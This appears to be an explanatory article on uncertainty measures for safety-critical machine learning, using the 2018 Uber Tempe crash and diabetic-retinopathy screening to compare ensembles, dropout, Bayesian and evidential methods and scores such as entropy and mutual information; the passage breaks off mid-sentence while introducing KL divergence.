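# Uncertainty measures in safety-critical machine learning, and what their disagreement means for reliability claims

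## Why a safety-critical system needs to know when it may be wrong

In machine learning, an uncertainty measure is a formula that turns a model's output for one input into a single number, which should be high when the model is likely to be wrong. Developers use these measures in systems that read medical scans, drive cars or do other work in which an error can injure someone. Two of the many available measures can flag different inputs when applied to the same model. This disagreement matters because a clinic uses the result to decide which scans a doctor must see, and a manufacturer may cite it as evidence that a product is safe.

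### The Tempe crash

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a test vehicle of Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Software was driving the vehicle, with one human operator on board. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found from the vehicle's data that the software changed its classification of the woman repeatedly in the last seconds and never labelled her a pedestrian. Radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, and the software labelled her a vehicle. At 5.2 seconds the lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, detected her as an unknown object, which the software labelled "other". At 4.2 seconds the label was "vehicle" again. Between 3.8 and 2.7 seconds it switched several times between "vehicle" and "other", then changed to "bicycle", to "other", and back to "bicycle".

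The software predicted an object's path from its class and its earlier positions, but it discarded those positions whenever the class changed. It also treated anything labelled "other" as stationary. As a result, it repeatedly treated a woman walking steadily towards the vehicle's lane as a new object with no earlier positions. The software registered an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, and then held back braking for one second. Uber had built in that delay because it feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. The operator got no alert when the delay began.

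The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road while she looked at her phone, not the classifier. It listed Uber's weak risk assessment and oversight among the contributing factors. It also concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the collision or make it less severe. The software also had no built-in assumption that people cross outside crosswalks. It could predict such a path only from measured velocity, and only while it kept classifying the object as a pedestrian.

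Still, a label that changes several times in three seconds is a poor basis for action, and even counting the changes would have given a crude measure of uncertainty. In Uber's design, the changes instead erased the evidence that the woman was moving. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changes. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber ran the sensor data from the crash through a September 2018 version and reported that it would have begun braking more than four seconds before impact. That version included other changes too, so the simulation does not show how much keeping the earlier positions helped.

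The NTSB's timeline lists labels but not probabilities, so it doesn't show whether the classifier's confidence was low throughout or high for one wrong label after another. If it was high, an alarm triggered by low confidence would not have gone off, but one triggered by the number of label changes would have.

### What makes a use safety-critical

*Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (Varshney, 2016) uses two conditions to define safety. An unwanted outcome is a safety matter only if its harm exceeds some threshold, and safety covers both risk, where the odds are known and expected harm can be calculated, and cases where the odds are unknown. Many models, such as one that picks compression levels for streaming video, do not need to flag their possible mistakes. A wrong level for a few seconds harms nobody, and the model chooses so often that its average error describes its performance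 well. A diagnostic model, by contrast, may be used on only a handful of patients, who may not resemble the people in its training data, so its average error on a large test set is a poor guide to its error on the next patient.

A safety-critical system can use an uncertainty estimate to decide which cases to hand over. In selective prediction, the model answers only when its uncertainty is below a threshold and passes other cases on, usually to a person. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025) gives the example of a tumour that a model cannot clearly classify as benign or malignant, which goes to a radiologist for review. Varshney groups this approach with electrical fuses and the dead man's switch on a train, because each stops the normal operation safely. Handing over is safe only if the person has time to act, and Uber's self-driving design left its operator to handle an emergency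 with about a second to go.

Where no one can take over, the uncertainty estimate can trigger a safe fallback. In Rabanser's example, a car in dense fog slows down or stops. The state it should reach is called a "minimal risk condition", and a 2018 Arizona order quoted by the NTSB gives a complete stop as an example. But stopping is not safe everywhere. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two fatal US crashes in which Teslas stood still in live traffic lanes with driver assistance engaged. Tesla redacted the reasons for the stops, so the crashes show how dangerous a stationary car can be, but not whether a fallback caused it to stop.

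The remaining use of an uncertainty estimate is to support a reliability claim before anyone uses the system. Such a claim states that the system's error rate, after uncertain cases are set aside, stays below a given limit under given conditions. Showing that the estimate will work across a whole population of future cases is harder than showing that it worked on one, and requires more than a good test score.

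In all three jobs, flagging too many inputs causes problems. A doctor has limited time to review cases, and a car that brakes at every shadow is hazardous. A measure that flagged every input would miss no errors but would be useless. Adoption has been slow, at least in medicine. Lechuga López, Elsharief and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning in Healthcare* that clinical applications do not commonly use uncertainty estimates, although moving a model to a different hospital is a known source of error.

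### A retinal-screening model

Screening for diabetic retinopathy is a good running example because researchers have tested uncertainty measures on it for years. Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, and this damage is a leading cause of blindness among working-age people. Timely treatment can prevent vision loss. Screening programmes therefore photograph the back of the eye and sort the images into five grades: 0 for no apparent disease; 1, 2 and 3 for mild, moderate and severe non-proliferative disease; and 4 for proliferative disease, in which abnormal new vessels grow. Some datasets add a category for images too poor to grade.

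The same grade can lead to different follow-up in different programmes. In *Design and Validation of a Responsible Artificial Intelligence-based System* (2025), grades 3 and 4 lead to a retina specialist, grade 2 to a primary-care review after six months, and grades 0 and 1 to a review after twelve. *HierarchiRetina* (2026) already counts grade 2 as a referral, along with ungradable images. Mistaking grade 2 for grade 1 is therefore a minor error under the first scheme but a missed referral under the second. An uncertainty measure cannot reflect this difference unless someone builds the follow-up rules into it.

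The idea of sending the uncertain images to a doctor goes back at least to Leibig, Allken and colleagues (2017), in *Leveraging uncertainty information from deep neural networks for disease detection*. They reduced the images' five grades to two classes, healthy and diseased. For each image, they ran the network many times with random parts of it switched off, a technique called dropout, and used the standard deviation of the resulting probabilities as the uncertainty. When they removed the most uncertain fifth of the 53,576 test images, accuracy on the rest reached at least 90%, compared with about 87% when they removed a fifth at random.

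The gain looks more modest in numbers of patients. At 87% accuracy, the model gets about 7,000 of the images wrong. If doctors took over the 10,700 most uncertain images, they would catch roughly 2,700 of those errors, compared with about 1,400 if the images were chosen at random. Up to 4,300 errors would remain among the images left to the model.

Leibig and colleagues also compared their models with the minimum standard for screening in the NHS, Britain's public health service. The standard requires 85% sensitivity, the share of diseased cases found, and 80% specificity, the share of healthy cases cleared. Depending on the network, task and dataset, the models met it when doctors took over between 0% and 20% of the images. This is an early form of a reliability claim, with an error rate, a share of cases set aside, and conditions that are so far limited to two collections of photographs.

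### Why a high probability is not evidence of being right

A five-grade model outputs a probability vector, which is five numbers between 0 and 1 that add up to 1, such as (0.02, 0.08, 0.60, 0.25, 0.05) for grades 0 to 4. The model's answer is the grade with the largest number, here grade 2. The actual chance that this answer is right may not be 60%.

The numbers come from a calculation called the softmax. The network first computes a raw score $z_k$ for each grade and then sets

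$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

Suppose grade 2 gets a raw score of 2 and the other four grades get 0. Its probability is then 0.65. If all the scores are three times as large, the answer stays the same but the probability rises to 0.99. Nothing in the formula ties the size of the scores to how often the model is right. Only training could do that, and *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2024) points out that training mainly rewards accurate answers. The usual training loss penalises confident mistakes on the training data to some extent, but this need not produce calibration, which is the agreement between the model's stated confidence and how often it is right.

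Rudner and Toner's other reason is that the vector has no entry for "none of the above". In their example, a model that classifies handwritten digits in zip codes is given an image of a squashed bug on the page, and its ten probabilities must still add up to one. A retinal model given a photograph of a different organ would likewise divide 100% among five grades of retinopathy. Adding a sixth output would not solve the problem, because nobody can collect training examples of every other kind of image the model might be given.

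Distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained and tested on and the data it receives in use, causes the same problem less obviously. A new hospital with a different camera may be enough. Varshney explains why low confidence, the usual warning sign, can be missing in these cases. A classifier is least confident near the boundary between two classes, which makes sense where training examples are plentiful, because the classes really do overlap there. Where there are no examples, the boundary's position reflects the assumptions built into the model, so distance from it is little evidence that a prediction is correct. An unfamiliar image can fall far from every boundary and receive a very high probability.

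A low probability is ambiguous too. Suppose a model divides its probability evenly between grades 1 and 2. The eye may be a borderline case on which experienced graders would disagree. This uncertainty is called aleatoric. It is attributed to randomness in the data, and more data would not remove it. Or the image may come from a camera that was not represented in the training data. This uncertainty is called epistemic. It comes from the model's lack of knowledge, and training on images from that camera could reduce it. The distinction is less firm than these definitions suggest. *One Scale, Four Texts* (2026) documents gaps and overlaps in published retinal grading texts. The disagreement they cause appears as randomness in the data, but a better-written rule might remove some of it.

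### Method, measure and metric

A single probability vector cannot distinguish an image of a borderline eye from one taken with an unfamiliar camera, so researchers often produce many vectors for the same image and compare them. Assessing reliability this way takes three steps. An uncertainty method makes the model output a distribution or a set of predictions, for example by running it repeatedly with dropout. An uncertainty measure turns that output for one image into a single number, such as the standard deviation that Leibig and colleagues used. An evaluation metric grades those numbers over a whole test set, for instance by the accuracy on the images that remain after the most uncertain ones are removed. Papers often blur these terms, and many call a measure a "metric". The distinction matters because changing the method, the measure or the metric can change the verdict on reliability.

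Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Not Just How Much, But Where*, give an example of each kind of change. They pooled 39,970 retinal photographs, merged the two most severe disease grades, and trained a network whose weights are probability distributions instead of fixed numbers. They ran each image through the network 30 times, drawing new weights each time. With the model answering 80% of the images, they measured what fraction of the answered images with moderate or worse disease it called safe.

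The fraction was 0.439 when the top probability of the averaged vector determined which images to set aside. It was 0.401 with entropy, which is high when the averaged probability spreads over several grades, and 0.339 with mutual information, which is high when the 30 predictions disagree with one another. The network and its predictions were the same in all three cases, so a hospital that set the limit at 0.35 would have accepted or rejected the system depending only on the formula used.

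Measures can differ this much because selective prediction depends on the order in which they rank the images. Spearman's rank correlation, the common way to compare two orders, is 1 if they are identical, 0 if they have no consistent relation and −1 if one is the exact reverse of the other. Two measures can have a high rank correlation and still select different images for review. Suppose one measure ranks five images A, B, C, D, E from most to least uncertain, and another ranks them A, C, B, D, E. The rank correlation is 0.9, but a doctor with time for only the two most uncertain images would review A and B under the first measure and A and C under the second.

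Order is also all that matters to AUROC, the most common metric for grading uncertainty scores. The letters stand for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", but the meaning is simple: the chance that a randomly chosen error gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen correct answer. A value of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 means that every error ranks above every correct answer. For detecting unfamiliar inputs, the definition is the same with unfamiliar and familiar inputs in place of errors and correct answers. AUROC does not reveal how many errors there are. A model that is wrong 1% of the time and one that is wrong 30% of the time can have the same value. (Medical papers, that of Leibig and colleagues among them, also use the area under this curve to grade how well a model separates diseased from healthy eyes, which is a different question.)

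In Toure and Stephens's second test case, changing the metric reversed a comparison between two uncertainty measures. They trained a model to predict deaths in intensive care and used the records of newborns as unfamiliar inputs. One metric was the average uncertainty on the newborns divided by the average on familiar patients. The summed variance of the class probabilities scored higher than mutual information on this ratio (1.71 to 1.61) but lower on AUROC (0.778 to 0.802). The scores varied so much within each group that a large difference between the averages did not mean a clean separation. Despite its faults, the top probability reached an AUROC of 0.688 on the same task, so it carried some information.

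Changing the method had the largest effect. Toure and Stephens proposed several measures for the retinal task and compared them by a metric that adds up missed dangerous cases over every possible share of cases answered, so lower scores are better. With the original network, a measure of disagreement about the dangerous grades alone scored best at 0.285, while a measure of confusion between safe and dangerous grades scored 0.416. When they switched to dropout and kept the same measures and metric, the confusion measure scored best at 0.197 and the disagreement measure scored 0.419. A clinic that had chosen its measure from the first experiment and then adopted dropout would have had a score more than twice that of the best measure available.

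## Methods that make a model produce uncertainty estimates

Changing the method made the largest difference in Toure and Stephens's experiments, and developers have many methods to choose from. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) survey these methods in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* and sort them by where their predictions come from. Some train several networks, some draw random variants of one network, and some calculate an uncertainty from a single run.

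### Rescaling a single output

The cheapest method keeps the single probability vector and corrects its confidence. In temperature scaling, the developer divides every raw score by one number $T$, the temperature, before applying the softmax:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

The developer fits $T$ after training, on labelled images that the network has not seen. In the earlier example, tripling the raw scores raised the top probability from 0.65 to 0.99, and a temperature of 3 brings it back to 0.65. The grade with the highest score stays the same, so accuracy does not change. At run time, the method adds one division per score.

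The temperature can still change which images a doctor sees. Suppose one image's top score is 1 above the score for one other grade and far above the scores for the remaining three, while a second image's top score is 2.5 above each of the other four. With $T = 1$, the top probabilities are 0.73 and 0.75, so the first image is more uncertain. With $T = 2$, they are 0.62 and 0.47, so the second image is more uncertain.

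Temperature scaling yields only one prediction per image, so there is no disagreement between predictions to measure. It also applies the same correction to every image, however unusual. Gillis and Trappenberg call it a strong baseline for the computation it requires, but warn that a model calibrated this way can remain confidently wrong under distribution shift. A temperature fitted on one hospital's photographs reflects the errors the model makes at that hospital.

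### Three networks grading one image

Suppose instead that three networks grade the same retinal photograph. They have the same architecture and the same training images, but training started from different random weights. They return these probabilities:

| | Grade 0 | Grade 1 | Grade 2 | Grade 3 | Grade 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Network B | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
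| Network C | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Average | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The last row comes from a formula that all methods with several predictions share. For $M$ predictions, the averaged probability of grade $k$ is

$$\bar p_k = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p_k^{(m)},$$

where $p_k^{(m)}$ is the probability that prediction $m$ gives to grade $k$.

If all three networks returned network C's row for another photograph, the average would be the same as in the table, but each network would give grades 1 and 2 about equal probability. In the table, A and B give high probabilities to different grades. The standard deviation of the grade 1 probability across the networks is 0.34 in the table and would be 0 for the other photograph.

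Each row is a probability distribution over five grades. Training thousands of networks and recording how often each possible row came up would give a distribution over distributions. The three rows are a small sample from it. If this distribution over rows is wide, the answer depends heavily on which network was trained, and most methods treat that width as epistemic uncertainty.

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) proposed deep ensembles as a simple alternative to Bayesian methods in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*. They trained every network on the full dataset, with a proper scoring rule as the loss, and recommended using five networks. Random starting weights and a random order of training images were enough to make the networks differ. Older ensemble methods often train each network on its own random draw from the data, which contains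 only about 63% of the distinct training examples, but this made their results worse.

A deep ensemble of five networks takes five times the computing resources of a single network to train, store and run. Gillis and Trappenberg still describe deep ensembles as the de facto gold standard, but they add that the advantage narrows once developers calibrate the individual networks.

An ensemble fails when its members learn nearly the same function, because they then agree even where they are all wrong. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) describes one remedy, the repulsive ensemble, which adds a training penalty when members' outputs are too similar. Attempts to reduce computation tend to make the problem worse. In BatchEnsemble, the members share one set of weights and differ only in small multipliers. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) report that these members make almost identical predictions,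 so the ensemble behaves more like a single network.

### Monte Carlo dropout

Monte Carlo dropout, the method in Leibig and colleagues' retinal study, obtains different predictions from one network by randomly switching off some of its units in each run. Developers normally use dropout only during training, to keep the units from depending too much on one another. In 2016 Gal and Ghahramani proposed leaving it on after training and averaging the predictions.

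The developer trains and stores only one network, but run time can be long. Thirty runs are six times as many as a five-member ensemble needs. Restricting dropout to the last layer saves most of that computation because the earlier layers run only once. According to Gillis and Trappenberg, this restriction recovers only part of the benefit.

The main weakness of dropout is that the spread of the predictions depends on the fraction of units switched off, which the developer chooses. If that fraction were close to zero, the thinned networks would make almost identical predictions for any given image. The thinned networks also share their weights, so their predictions are highly correlated. Gillis and Trappenberg conclude that dropout tends to underestimate epistemic uncertainty, particularly far from the training data.

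### Bayesian approximations

Gal and Ghahramani justified dropout as a rough form of Bayesian calculation. A Bayesian neural network starts from a prior, a probability distribution over all possible settings of the weights before any data come in. The training data turn the prior into a posterior, which gives more probability to settings that explain the labels well. The network's prediction is an average over all settings, weighted by the posterior:

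$$p(y \mid x, \mathcal{D}) = \int p(y \mid x, w)\, p(w \mid \mathcal{D})\, dw.$$

Here $x$ is the image, $y$ the grade, $w$ the weights and $\mathcal{D}$ the training data. If a developer could draw $M$ settings of the weights from the posterior, averaging their predictions with the earlier formula would estimate this integral. With more data, the posterior narrows and the predictions converge, so epistemic uncertainty shrinks, as it should. But nobody can calculate the posterior exactly for a modern network, so practical methods replace it with something simpler.

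Variational inference represents each weight with a separate bell curve. Training adjusts the centres and widths of the curves to bring their combined distribution as close as possible to the posterior. At run time, the software draws new weights from the curves for each run, as in Toure and Stephens's first retinal experiment. The method doubles the number of values to learn, and every further prediction requires another run.

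Researchers disagree about whether variational inference underestimates or overestimates uncertainty. *Neural-Inspired Posterior Approximation (NIPA)* (2026) states that variational methods with independent distributions tend to underestimate posterior uncertainty. *Accelerating Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that variational uncertainties for predictions tend to be too large compared with those from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which needs much more computation but converges to the true posterior. The variational uncertainties also often fail to rise where training data are sparse.

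Both can be right. Suppose two weights each have a variance of 1 under the true posterior, with a correlation of 0.9. The closest approximation with independent curves gives each weight a variance of only 0.19. Under this approximation, the sum of the weights has a variance of 0.38 instead of 3.8, and their difference has a variance of 0.38 instead of 0.2. The approximation is therefore far too confident about a prediction that depends on the sum and not confident enough about one that depends on the difference.

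The Laplace approximation starts from an ordinary trained network. The developer measures how steeply the training loss rises as the weights move away from their final values, then fits a bell curve over the weights that is narrow in the steep directions and wide in the flat ones. Most developers do this only for the last layer. They don't need to retrain the network, and a formula can give the prediction averaged over the curve in a single run. But this treats the weights in all the earlier layers as certain. If those layers turn a photograph from a new camera into misleading numbers, the spread in the last layer's weights may not reveal the problem.

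A neural network's training loss has many valleys, each containing weight settings that fit the data well. Variational inference and the Laplace approximation usually describe the area around just one, which is a further limitation of both. *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* (2025) calls this a crude approximation, and *Position* (2026), which argues for sampling from the posterior instead, makes the same observation. Dropout also stays close to one solution. The members of a deep ensemble usually end up in different valleys, so they can fit the same training photographs and still disagree about an unfamiliar one. Gillis and Trappenberg attribute the ensembles' better results to this.

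### Comparing an input with the training data

A more direct way to detect an unfamiliar photograph is to check whether it resembles the training photographs. The layer before a network's output turns each image into a list of numbers, called its features. After training, the developer records where the features of the training images lie. At run time, the software measures how far a new image's features are from those of the training images.

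Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification (DUQ) estimates uncertainty from the new image's distance to the centre of each class. Deep Deterministic Uncertainty (DDU) fits bell-shaped clusters to the training features and calculates how dense they are around the new image. The Spectral-Normalized Neural Gaussian Process (SNGP) replaces the last layer with an approximate Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty typically grows with distance from its training points. All three need about one run per image and, in normal use, don't produce a set of varying predictions. Gillis and Trappenberg report that SNGP matches a deep ensemble in calibration and in detecting out-of-distribution inputs.

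These methods work only if the network gives unfamiliar images different features from those it gives familiar ones. An ordinary network might give a photograph of another organ much the same features as a healthy retina, because its training doesn't require it to separate them. Developers therefore constrain the network during training so that very different images keep different features. Gillis and Trappenberg caution that the result is sensitive to the architecture and to training choices.

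Density also misses ordinary borderline cases. A photo of an eye between grades 1 and 2, taken with a familiar camera, may resemble thousands of training images, so its density is high even though the grade is ambiguous. DDU covers such cases with a separate score computed from the softmax output.

### Evidential networks

Evidential deep learning needs only one run as well, but its output describes a whole distribution over distributions. For each grade $k$ the network outputs a number $e_k$ of at least zero, called evidence. The software then calculates

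$$\alpha_k = e_k + 1, \qquad S = \sum_k \alpha_k, \qquad \bar p_k = \frac{\alpha_k}{S}, \qquad u = \frac{K}{S},$$

where $K$ is the number of grades. The values $\alpha_k$ define a Dirichlet distribution, a standard formula for a distribution over probability vectors. Their proportions set the average vector, and their sum $S$ sets how tightly the possible vectors cluster around it. The score $u$, called vacuity, is a common measure of epistemic uncertainty for these networks.

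With five grades and no evidence, each grade gets a probability of 0.2 and $u$ is 1. If the network outputs evidence of 4 for grade 1 and 4 for grade 2, each of the two gets a probability of 0.38, and $u$ is also 0.38. With evidence of 40 for each, the probabilities are 0.48 and $u$ falls to 0.06. In principle, one run can therefore distinguish an eye for which the model has little evidence from a familiar kind of borderline eye.

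Training is difficult because each training photograph comes with a single grade, which helps to correct the average vector but gives no information about how wide the distribution around it should be. Developers therefore add a regulariser, a penalty that pulls the output towards zero evidence, and choose a weight $\lambda$ for it. Gillis and Trappenberg list sensitivity to this penalty among the known weaknesses, along with overconfidence on inputs very unlike the training data. Prior networks, a related design, address the overconfidence by training on examples of unfamiliar images, but this works only to the extent that those examples represent the images the model later receives.

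### The dispute over evidential networks

Critics argue that the resulting score does not measure lack of knowledge at all. Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, worked out the output that such training aims for. For a widely used group of losses it is

$$\alpha_k = 1 + \frac{\eta_k}{\lambda},$$

where $\eta_k$ is the true probability of grade $k$ for that image. The true probabilities add up to 1, so $S$ equals $K + 1/\lambda$. With five grades and a $\lambda$ of 0.01, $S$ is 105 and $u$ is 0.048, whether the developer has a thousand training photographs or a million. Epistemic uncertainty should shrink as data accumulate, but the amount of data does not appear in this target.

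Shen and colleagues also trained evidential networks on samples of increasing size. Accuracy rose, but the average mutual information calculated from the Dirichlet stayed almost constant. They concluded that these networks are better understood as out-of-distribution detectors that learn to output a large $S$ for familiar images.

In *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024) compared the outputs of evidential networks with a direct estimate of how much predictions depend on the training sample. They drew 100 training sets from the same artificial source, trained an ordinary network on each and recorded how widely the predictions varied. Evidential networks gave clearly different spreads, especially where there were no training data. Without a regulariser, one common type of loss shrank the spread to almost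 nothing. With one, the regularisation strength $\lambda$ determined the total uncertainty over the training points, which they call an "uncertainty budget". They accept that the scores may still rank inputs well, which is all that detecting out-of-distribution inputs requires.

The defence has changed over time. *Deep Evidential Regression* (2019), which applies the approach to numerical predictions, rejects the charge that it "conflates aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty". Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Evidential Deep Learning*, concede that the score does not fall to zero with unlimited data. They argue that it instead measures distributional uncertainty, their term for doubt about the right probability vector for an image, given one fixed network. The score does not include doubt about the network's weights because the method uses only one setting of them.

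To support this reading, Liu and colleagues tested increasingly corrupted images. Vacuity rose together with the mutual information and the variance of the Dirichlet, while an ensemble's epistemic uncertainty followed a different trend. The agreement is limited evidence, because all three scores come from the same Dirichlet and fall as $S$ grows. The experiment confirms that vacuity summarises the width of the Dirichlet, but not that the width is correct.

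*An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026) offers a more modest defence of evidential learning, which it uses to model how people click on ranked results. It drops the theoretical claim, accepting that training does not lead to the right shape of distribution, and treats the score as a useful heuristic. It relies on a regulariser and early stopping to keep the distribution from collapsing to a point.

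Critics and defenders agree more on practice than on theory. A retinal clinic can test whether an evidential score ranks photographs well enough to select some for review. It cannot take a vacuity of 0.05 as evidence that the network was trained on enough eyes of that kind, because a different $\lambda$ would have produced a different value. To fix this, Shen and colleagues suggest training several networks on random subsets of the data, then training one evidential network to reproduce the spread of their predictions. The clinic would still need only one run per photograph, but the developer would have to train all the networks.

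### Why two methods give different spreads for the same image

Different methods can give very different values for the same uncertainty measure. Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, estimated mutual information for images of handwritten digits using dropout and a reweighting method. The reweighting method takes a single trained network and approximates how its weights would shift if some training images counted for more and others for less. Its estimates were about ten times smaller than those from dropout. Jain and Bates suspect that reweighting misses the variation between training runs because it starts from only one run.

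In their main experiment, Jain and Bates separated the variation caused by randomness in training from the variation caused by reweighting the data. Across four datasets, the data component was between 0.21 and 0.55 times as large as the training component. A deep ensemble keeps the data fixed, so it captures only the training component. It omitted the most on the only medical dataset, which had 900 training photographs of skin lesions. By the reported ratios, the ensemble's estimate there is a little over half of the two components combined, compared with nearly four-fifths on CIFAR-10, a standard collection with 50,000 small training photographs.

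The methods therefore estimate different quantities. Variational inference and the Laplace approximation simplify the posterior in different ways, and dropout corresponds to a posterior whose shape depends on the dropout rate. A deep ensemble samples the outcomes of repeated training. DUQ, DDU and evidential networks use one fixed setting of the weights, so they do not approximate a posterior over weights.

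These differences can be hard to see when data is plentiful. In a curve-fitting example in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, four methods, including a variational network and a repulsive ensemble, gave similar uncertainty bands within the range of the training data. Outside that range, the bands depended on each method's assumptions. A test set from the same hospital as the training data may therefore show little difference between two methods that would disagree on images from a new camera.

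No method always gives the widest spread. *Quantifying Out-of-Training Uncertainty of Neural-Network based Turbulence Closures* (2025) compared neural networks that supply a missing part of a fluid-flow model. Deep ensembles had the smallest spread, variational inference a larger one, and dropout the largest, although dropout has a reputation for underestimating uncertainty. The dropout networks were also more accurate than the variational ones, despite their wider spread.

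Researchers need a reference to judge which spread is closest to the true posterior. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues, 2021) produced one with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. This method simulates a particle sliding over a surface whose shape depends on the posterior, and records its position at intervals. Each position is a setting of the weights, and over a long enough run the recorded settings follow the true posterior. The calculation for CIFAR-10 took as much computing as more than 60 million ordinary passes through the training data, too much for everyday use.

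The less computationally demanding methods gave predictive distributions clearly different from this reference. Deep ensembles came closer to it than standard variational inference did, even though the ensemble procedure doesn't use a posterior. Gillis and Trappenberg still treat the reference as the gold standard for checking approximations.

However, a method that closely approximates the true posterior is not necessarily safe. When Izmailov and colleagues tested the networks on images with noise and other distortions, deep ensembles were consistently more robust than the reference, and under heavy distortion even a single ordinary network outperformed it. The true posterior is correct only relative to the prior and model that the developer assumed, and either may be unsuitable for images from a new camera.

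## Entropy, mutual information and other scores computed from the same predictions

Developers can choose from many formulas to turn a method's predictions into one number per image. *UncertaintyZoo* (Wu, Quan and colleagues, 2025) collects 29 ways of scoring uncertainty in one toolkit for language models. Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) present *probly*, a library that lets developers pair methods and measures almost freely, and note that users usually get little help in choosing between them.

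### Scores for a single prediction

The simplest scores need only one probability vector $p$, which may come from a single network or from averaging an ensemble. One minus the top probability is

$$1-\max_k p_k.$$

If the probabilities are correct, this is the chance that the model's answer is wrong. The margin is the largest probability minus the second largest. A small margin means high uncertainty, so developers rank images from the smallest margin upwards. Predictive entropy uses the probabilities of all the grades:

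$$H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k,$$

where a grade with zero probability adds nothing. With natural logarithms, the entropy of five grades runs from 0, when one grade has all the probability, to 1.61, when the grades share it equally. Raising $e$ to the power of the entropy gives a more readable number, the count of equally likely grades that would be just as uncertain.

Here are the scores for two images:

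| | (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0, 0) | (0.6, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| One minus the top probability | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Margin | 0 | 0.5 |
| Entropy | 0.69 | 1.23 |
| Equivalent number of equally likely grades | 2 | 3.4 |

The margin and one minus the top probability both rank the left image as more uncertain, but entropy ranks the right image higher. Both orders are reasonable. The model's top grade is more likely to be wrong for the left image, but almost all of the probability there is on two grades, while every grade remains possible for the right image.

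The right image is also more worrying for a screening clinic. Its probabilities for grades 2, 3 and 4 add up to 0.3, so the patient has a 30% chance of needing a referral under the stricter of the two follow-up schemes described earlier, compared with 0% for the left image. Entropy ranks the right image first only by luck, because it ignores which grades the probabilities belong to. An image with probabilities (0, 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0) would have the same entropy as the left image, 0.69, but a 50% chance of needing a referral.

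The margin and the top probability can also disagree. An image with predicted probabilities (0.4, 0.15, 0.15, 0.15, 0.15) has a margin of 0.25 and a one-minus-top score of 0.6. It ranks as less uncertain than the left image by margin but more uncertain by top probability.

With only two classes, the three scores always give the same order, because the top probability determines the other one. Consistent with this, Wu and colleagues report that, for each of the two models they tested on detecting vulnerable code, the margin and the top probability had exactly the same correlation with correctness. A comparison on a two-class task therefore cannot show which of these scores ranks images better.

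### Scores for disagreement between predictions

When computed from an ensemble's average prediction, these scores don't show whether its members disagree. In the earlier example of three networks grading one photograph, two networks each gave 0.90 to a different grade, and the average was (0.02, 0.48, 0.48, 0.01, 0.01). The entropy of that average is 0.87, and it would be the same if all three networks had predicted exactly those probabilities.

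Mutual information separates the two cases by subtracting the average entropy of the single predictions:

$$I = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H\big(p^{(m)}\big).$$

In the example, the two confident networks each have an entropy of 0.43 and the undecided one has 0.87. The average is 0.58, so the mutual information is 0.29. It would be 0 if all three networks returned the undecided vector. Researchers usually call $H(\bar p)$ the total uncertainty, the average entropy the aleatoric part, and the mutual information the epistemic part.

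A second way to measure disagreement is the variance of the predicted probabilities, usually added up over the grades:

$$V = \sum_k \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\big(p_k^{(m)}-\bar p_k\big)^2.$$

Leibig and colleagues used its square root for a single class. *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection* (2018) calls such uses of variance somewhat ad hoc, but offers a reason why they work: variance is the leading term when mutual information is written out as a series. Toure and Stephens expand the entropy itself and get a version that weights each grade:

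$$I \approx \frac{1}{2}\sum_k \frac{\mathrm{Var}[p_k]}{\bar p_k}.$$

On 7,948 retinal test images, this approximation and exact mutual information had a rank correlation of 0.998.

Dividing by the average probability matters most for rare grades. Suppose two networks put the chance of referable disease at 45% and 55% for one image, and at 1% and 11% for another. The estimates differ by ten percentage points for both images, so the variance is the same, but the mutual information is 0.005 for the first image and 0.026 for the second, about five times as high.

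Researchers disagree about whether epistemic uncertainty should change when all the predictions move by the same amount. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) discusses a proposed axiom that says it should not. Variance satisfies this axiom, but mutual information violates it. Toure and Stephens argue that a safety-critical system is better off with a measure that violates it. The variance of a probability with average $\bar p_k$ cannot exceed $\bar p_k(1-\bar p_k)$, so a grade whose probability averages 1% can contribute at most about 0.01, however strongly the networks disagree about it. In Toure and Stephens's retinal data, the most severe grade averaged about 6%, and variance restricted to the dangerous grades did worse than plain entropy.

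Like entropy, mutual information does not depend on which grades are involved. In that study, it was 0.024 when the model classified a severe case as healthy and 0.027 when the model placed a severe case only one grade too low. The separate terms of the weighted sum did differ between these errors. For the complete misses, the disagreement was concentrated on the grade just below the severe one, and for the milder errors the term for healthy eyes was raised.

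The last common type of score compares the predictions with one another in pairs. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

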